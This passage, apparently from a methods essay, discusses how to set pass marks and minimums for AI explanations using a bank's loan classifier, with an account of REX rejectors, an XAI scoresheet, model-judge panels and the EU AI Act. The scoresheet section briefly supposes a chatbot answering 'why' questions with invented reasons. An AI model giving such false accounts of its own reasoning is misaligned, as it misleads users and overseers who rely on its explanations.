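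Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, and it covers only attributions for single outputs. It includes two entries of a profile but omits compactness and everything else that depends on the reader. The checklist is meant to help people decide whether an attribution suits the user's question, yet none of its ten items records who the user is. Chang's point about comparisons suggests adding an eleventh item that states the purpose for which the explanation should be good.

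### Whether choosing is weighing

The main argument for a composite score is that somebody has to choose in the end. This is also an objection to profiles, which on this view merely hide the weights.

This is largely true. If the bank picks A over B and values the properties by a sum like *V*, then 0.10*s* + 6*c* must be less than 0.05. So it must value a point of stability at less than half a point of faithfulness, and a saved feature at less than 0.0083 of a point. Anyone who thinks stability matters more than that can object to the choice.

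But the bank's choice of A only limits what its weights could be. Many pairs of exchange rates would lead to A, and the bank need not hold any particular pair. Some choices don't imply an exchange rate at all. The bank can reject D without one, and a bank that puts faithfulness first would refuse to trade it at any rate. If two methods are on a par, the bank may reasonably choose either, provided it doesn't claim that its choice is better.

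A published total also applies one person's weights to every reader, which a private choice from a profile doesn't. A developer looking for a fault might choose A for its faithfulness, while the staff who write to applicants might prefer C, with its four features. Both can use the same profile, but neither could recover the scores they need from a total that puts B first.

The objection shows that using a profile still requires judgement, which is a reason to record that judgement rather than publish a total instead. Alice never sees the five methods, because the bank chooses for her. If the bank chooses B, it can state that it gave up 0.05 of faithfulness to make its explanations more stable and six features shorter. Alice or a regulator can then argue that this was the wrong trade-off for someone who needs to find a mistake in her credit record.

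## Setting a pass mark and testing it against use

Even after the bank has chosen method B, some of the method's explanations will be too poor to send. The bank therefore needs a *pass mark*, a score below which it withholds an explanation and has a clerk write to the applicant instead. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for explanations that are "sufficiently faithful", but how faithful an explanation must be depends on its use and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

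### The cost of each mistake

The bank can make two mistakes: sending a bad explanation, at a cost *S*, and withholding a good one, at a cost *W*. If *q* is the chance that an explanation with a given score is good, sending it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*S* and withholding it has an expected cost of *qW*. The bank should send it when

*q* > *S*/(*S* + *W*).

The value that *q* must exceed depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so nobody has to express either in money. If misleading an applicant is four times as bad as having a clerk write an unnecessary letter, *q* must exceed 0.8. A developer looking for a bug may lose about as much from either mistake, so *q* need only exceed 0.5. For a doctor, a bad explanation might be nine times as bad as the other mistake, so *q* must exceed 0.9.

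To convert *q* into a pass mark, the evaluator needs to know how often explanations with each score turn out to be good. Suppose analysts examine 100 explanations in each of four score bands and get these results, which are invented for illustration.

| Faithfulness score | Good explanations | Developer | Applicant | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 58 | Send | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 71 | Send | Withhold | Withhold |
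| 0.7 to 0.8 | 84 | Send | Send | Withhold |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 93 | Send | Send | Send |

The pass marks are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the same metric. They also don't depend much on exact estimates of how bad each error is. If the bank's staff agree only that misleading an applicant is between three and five times as bad as sending an unnecessary letter, the minimum for *q* lies between 0.75 and 0.83, and the pass mark for applicants stays at 0.7.

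The second column is the difficult part because the analysts need a way to recognise a good explanation without relying on the metric. Otherwise, the table will only compare the metric with itself.

### A minimum for each property

If a pass mark applies only to the composite score, a false explanation can pass because it is short. A property needs its own minimum if falling below it would make the explanation useless, whatever its other scores. For Alice, faithfulness needs a minimum because a short, stable account of the wrong reason doesn't help her. Compactness probably doesn't need one, because she could still learn something from a list that is two features too long.

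Each extra minimum also rejects more explanations. If each minimum alone rejects 10% of them, three together reject between 10% and 30%, or 27% if the failures are independent. With independent failures, twelve minimums, one for each Co-12 property, would reject 72%. An evaluator who wants all twelve must therefore set most of them very low or withhold most explanations.

### Eighty-two passes out of 100

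A bank or regulator may also set a minimum for the method, for example that at least 80% of its explanations must pass. Suppose the bank tests a random sample of 100 explanations and 82 pass. Another sample might have given 78 or 86, so the result needs a margin of uncertainty. The *Wilson interval* provides one:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of explanations, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.82 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.88. It includes 0.80, so the test has neither shown nor refuted that the method meets the requirement.

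With 100 explanations, the bank would need at least 88 passes to show that the true rate is above 80%, and 72 or fewer would show that it is below. Any result from 73 to 87 would be inconclusive. If the observed pass rate stayed at 82%, the bank would need about 1,540 explanations to show that the true rate is above 80%. Someone should therefore decide before the test what happens if the result is inconclusive. A regulator who requires proof that the rate is above 80% would demand 88 passes, while one who acts only on proof that it is below 80% would accept 73.

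The overall pass rate can also be acceptable when the rate for one group is low. Suppose 20 of the 100 explanations went to applicants at one branch and only 10 of those passed, while 72 of the other 80 did. The interval for the branch runs from 30% to 70%, so even this small sample shows that its rate is below 80%, although the overall result is inconclusive.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the test. If the test passes every good explanation but also three in ten bad ones, 82 passes out of 100 correspond to about 74 good explanations. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting this overestimate.

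### Learning which explanations to withhold

Some systems already withhold a model's output and pass the case to a person when the model is uncertain or the input is unlike its training data. Stradiotti and colleagues argue that systems should also do this when the explanation is poor, because a model that relies on an irrelevant feature can be both confident and accurate. Their method, REX, trains a second program, called a *rejector*, to recognise poor explanations.

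The training labels count an explanation as good only if it meets separate minimums for faithfulness, stability and plausibility. The labels for faithfulness and stability come from computed metrics. To label plausibility on five datasets, Stradiotti and colleagues simulated a human judge by listing features that should or should not matter. They used clinical guidelines for the two medical datasets. The rejector learns to predict the combined label from the attribution and its measured faithfulness and stability.

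The reported measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a rejector scores a random good explanation above a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. These results are for a model that judges from brain recordings whether someone is asleep.

| Basis for withholding | AUROC |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.77 |
| Plausibility alone | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness alone | 0.67 |
| Stability alone | 0.57 |
| The explanation is unlike earlier ones | 0.57 |
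| The input is unlike earlier ones | 0.54 |
| The model is uncertain | 0.24 |

REX did much better than either computed metric alone, but hardly better than a rejector trained only on plausibility. Its lead over that rejector, averaged over the five datasets, was at least 13%. Part of the lead is built in, because the labels combine three properties and REX receives measurements of two of them.

The score of 0.24 means that on this dataset the model's most confident outputs tended to have the worst explanations. Withholding confident outputs instead of uncertain ones would have scored 0.76, almost as high as REX, but nobody would have known to do that without seeing the labels.

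Stradiotti and colleagues also tested REX against people's opinions. They recruited 175 people with knowledge of football to rate explanations of a model's estimates of the probability that a shot becomes a goal. Each participant saw 30 shots, with the players' positions, the model's estimate and arrows showing how each feature had affected it, and rated their agreement with each explanation from 1 to 5. This produced five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. After removing careless participants and explanations on which the raters disagreed, the researchers labelled an explanation poor if its average rating was below 3.

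REX scored 0.64, and the next best rejector scored 0.53. Withholding the outputs for unusual shots scored 0.39, so withholding those for ordinary shots would have scored 0.61. The standard deviation was 0.05 for REX and 0.07 for that rule, so it isn't clear that REX learned much more from the ratings than to favour explanations of unusual shots.

These ratings measure agreement, so they can't identify an unfaithful explanation that sounds right. A rejector trained on them would also tend to withhold the correct explanation that the wolf classifier relied on snow. The user might benefit, since REX withholds the classification too. But the rejected explanations should go to whoever maintains the classifier, because they may reveal the fault.

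Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the rejector's threshold to withhold either as many cases as people have time to handle or the same share as were poor in the training data. Neither rule accounts for how serious each of the two mistakes is. If the bank followed the first rule, it would send more bad explanations when half its clerks were on holiday.

### A scoresheet without numbers

An evaluator can also set minimum standards for a whole system by listing what it must be able to explain. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, designed a one-page form for this purpose. Despite its name, it contains tick boxes and short answers instead of scores. It covers:

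- access to the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts in the field;
- *veracity*, meaning whether explanations reflect the system's actual reasons (low or high), and the steps taken to ensure this;
- general information about how the system works and how well;
- explanations of individual outputs, including whether they adapt to the user, state their confidence and say how far they generalise;
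- the questions the system can answer, such as "why?", "why not?" and "what if?", and whether it does so automatically.

They compare the form with two simpler instruments. One, by Hoffman and colleagues, gives each system a single number from 1 to 7. The other, IEEE P7001, is an engineering standard for transparency with a separate scale for each of five groups: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winikoff and colleagues summarise the levels for end users as follows.

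| Level | What the system provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | General information about how it works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you do that?" |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

These levels measure what kinds of explanation a system offers, not whether its explanations are true. Judging by the summary, a chatbot that answered "why" and "what if" questions with invented reasons could reach level 4. When Winikoff and colleagues filled in their form for ChatGPT as a travel adviser, it did well on the range of questions it could answer, but they found no information about any steps to make the answers reflect its real reasons. They recorded that a service robot's explanations were reliable, but that developers had to piece them together by hand from its logs. A single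 rating might score the two systems equally, although a person who needs a true answer could use only the robot's explanations.

Veracity is the form's weakest item because the form doesn't define the line between low and high. Winikoff and colleagues have high confidence in explanations generated directly from the part of the system that makes the decisions. But attention weights also come directly from a network, and researchers still dispute whether they explain its outputs. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest a more demanding check, which is to look for two cases that the system treated differently even though every fact in the explanation of one is true of both. If the bank refused Alice "because of her income" but approved someone with the same income, her explanation is incomplete.

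An organisation can set a pass mark by filling in the form beforehand with the answers it requires. Winikoff and colleagues suggest this for a bank commissioning a loan system. They advise first identifying the users, their goals and the risks, because all three affect whether a description is adequate. So far, only they have used the form.

### Whether higher scores help people

A pass mark on a computed metric is useful only if people do better with explanations that pass. There is little evidence that they do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) studied how useful attribution methods are and whether the usual metrics reflect their usefulness. In experiments with 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios, they found that how much a method helped people understand a model varied widely between scenarios. A method's general score can't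 predict that variation, so a bank can't assume that a method that scores well on photographs will help its loan officers. Colin and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for different kinds of information to give people, as well as better attributions.

Other researchers predict which explanations people like instead of how well people perform with them. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) introduces PASTA, a benchmark of 20 explanation methods on four image datasets. A program trained to reproduce human preferences computes the PASTA-score, which the paper plots against faithfulness metrics but does not use to replace them. The score may depend on the task. When Stradiotti and colleagues adapted it to their football data and trained it on the ratings in that data, it scored only 0.53.

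A direct test of a pass mark would give one group explanations that passed, another group explanations that failed, and a third group no explanations. Suppose reviewers check a loan classifier that is wrong one time in five and get these invented results.

| Explanation shown | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 90% | 80% |
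| Failed | 52% | 80% | 74% |
| Passed | 55% | 88% | 81% |

Reviewers caught about as many errors with explanations that failed the pass mark as with those that passed. But the failed explanations also made reviewers reject many correct outputs, so these reviewers did worse overall than those with no explanation. A study that counted only the errors caught would not show the pass mark's main benefit, which is screening out these harmful explanations, or how little the passed explanations added.

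Studies that correlate a metric with human performance across methods are limited by the number of methods they compare. With six methods, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adding participants makes each method's result more precise but does not lower this threshold, because there are still only six points to correlate.

### A panel of models as judges

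Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have trained or selected programs to use in place of human participants. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of five models that can process images and text to judge explanations from *concept bottleneck models*. These image classifiers first score named concepts, such as "red wing", and then add up the weighted scores to choose a class. Each explanation lists the concepts with the largest contributions, up to five.

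To check the panel, Karadag and colleagues showed people, mostly students, an image, its true class, and the outputs and explanations of two classifiers. Participants chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 pairs, and all three agreed on only 31% of them. Each model on the panel scored every explanation from 1 to 9 without seeing the other explanation in the pair. The explanation with the higher total score counted as the panel's choice.

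| Human judgements compared with the panel | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 70.7% | 50% |
| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9% | 35% |
| Clear and unanimous preferences | 83.3% | 50% |

The 70.7% is the best result from 21 combinations of judge and rating scale. Karadag and colleagues used the same human judgements to choose that combination and to calculate its score, so a fresh set would probably give a somewhat lower figure. The 83.3% could be based on as few as 24 comparisons, judging by the percentages for each dataset.

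Ties may also explain part of the panel's advantage over its members. The best single model agreed with 63.3% of clear preferences, but giving two explanations the same score counted as an error, and a sum of five scores produces fewer ties. When human ties were included, the best single model reached 57.5% agreement, slightly more than the panel.

Even perfect agreement with people wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful. Suppose a concept labelled "red wing" responds to green leaves in the background. For a photograph of a red-winged bird among green leaves, the explanation would include "red wing", and both people and models would rate it highly because the wing is visible. The contributions could be exactly right, since they come from the classifier's own final sum, but the label would misdescribe what the classifier had detected. Finding the error requires changing the wing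 or the leaves and running the classifier again.

The instructions to the panel have the same limitation. Under the item called "concept faithfulness", the panel judges whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", which is a measure of plausibility. Karadag and colleagues themselves caution that a top ranking doesn't prove an explanation fully faithful.

The benchmark extends the panel's judgement to classifiers that the human study left out. One of them, CaBM, ranks first on both datasets where it was available, and three of the people who helped build CaBM also co-wrote the benchmark. The ranking may still be right, but nobody has checked it against human preferences for CaBM.

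### What the EU AI Act requires

Where the law requires an explanation, it might also be expected to set the pass mark. Two articles of the EU AI Act are relevant. Article 13 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 13*) covers what the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system, owes the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Article 86 (quoted here from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*) covers what the deployer owes a person affected by a decision.

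| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Provider | Deployer |
| To whom | Deployer | Person affected |
| Standard for the explanation | System "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output; instructions "concise, complete, correct and clear" | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Starting date | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2026, formally |
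| Numerical threshold | None | None |

Article 86 applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

Most likely, people have had this right since August 2026 but can't use it until December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions to the general start date of 2 August 2026. But a Council of the EU working paper on the proposed delay noted that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies,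 even though duties such as Article 86 "may already apply".

Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the bank installed its classifier before December 2027 and did not significantly change its design afterwards, Alice might have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

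Article 13 keeps the 2021 proposal's phrase "appropriate type and degree of transparency" but gives no unit or minimum. A manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs notes that Article 86 doesn't tell companies in detail how to comply. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), has asked the EU for guidelines to make explanations meaningful and actionable.

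The amended Act provides for European Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13 but not Article 86. Technical standards might eventually supply measurements, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists delays in developing those standards as one reason for the postponement.

The four adjectives in Article 13 closely match compactness, completeness, faithfulness and clear composition. However, they describe the instructions that accompany a system, not its explanations of individual outputs. The Act also doesn't specify how much completeness a provider may give up to be concise.

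For now, a bank has to translate the wording into its own tests. It might decide that an explanation gives the "main elements" of a refusal if the factors listed account for at least 80% of the gap between the applicant's score and the passing score. It might call an explanation "clear" if nine out of ten people in a trial can say which factor counted most. With these figures, the bank could apply the same standard to every applicant, and a regulator could examine that standard. They wouldn't bind a court, which could find that an explanation that met both pass marks still gave Alice too little information.
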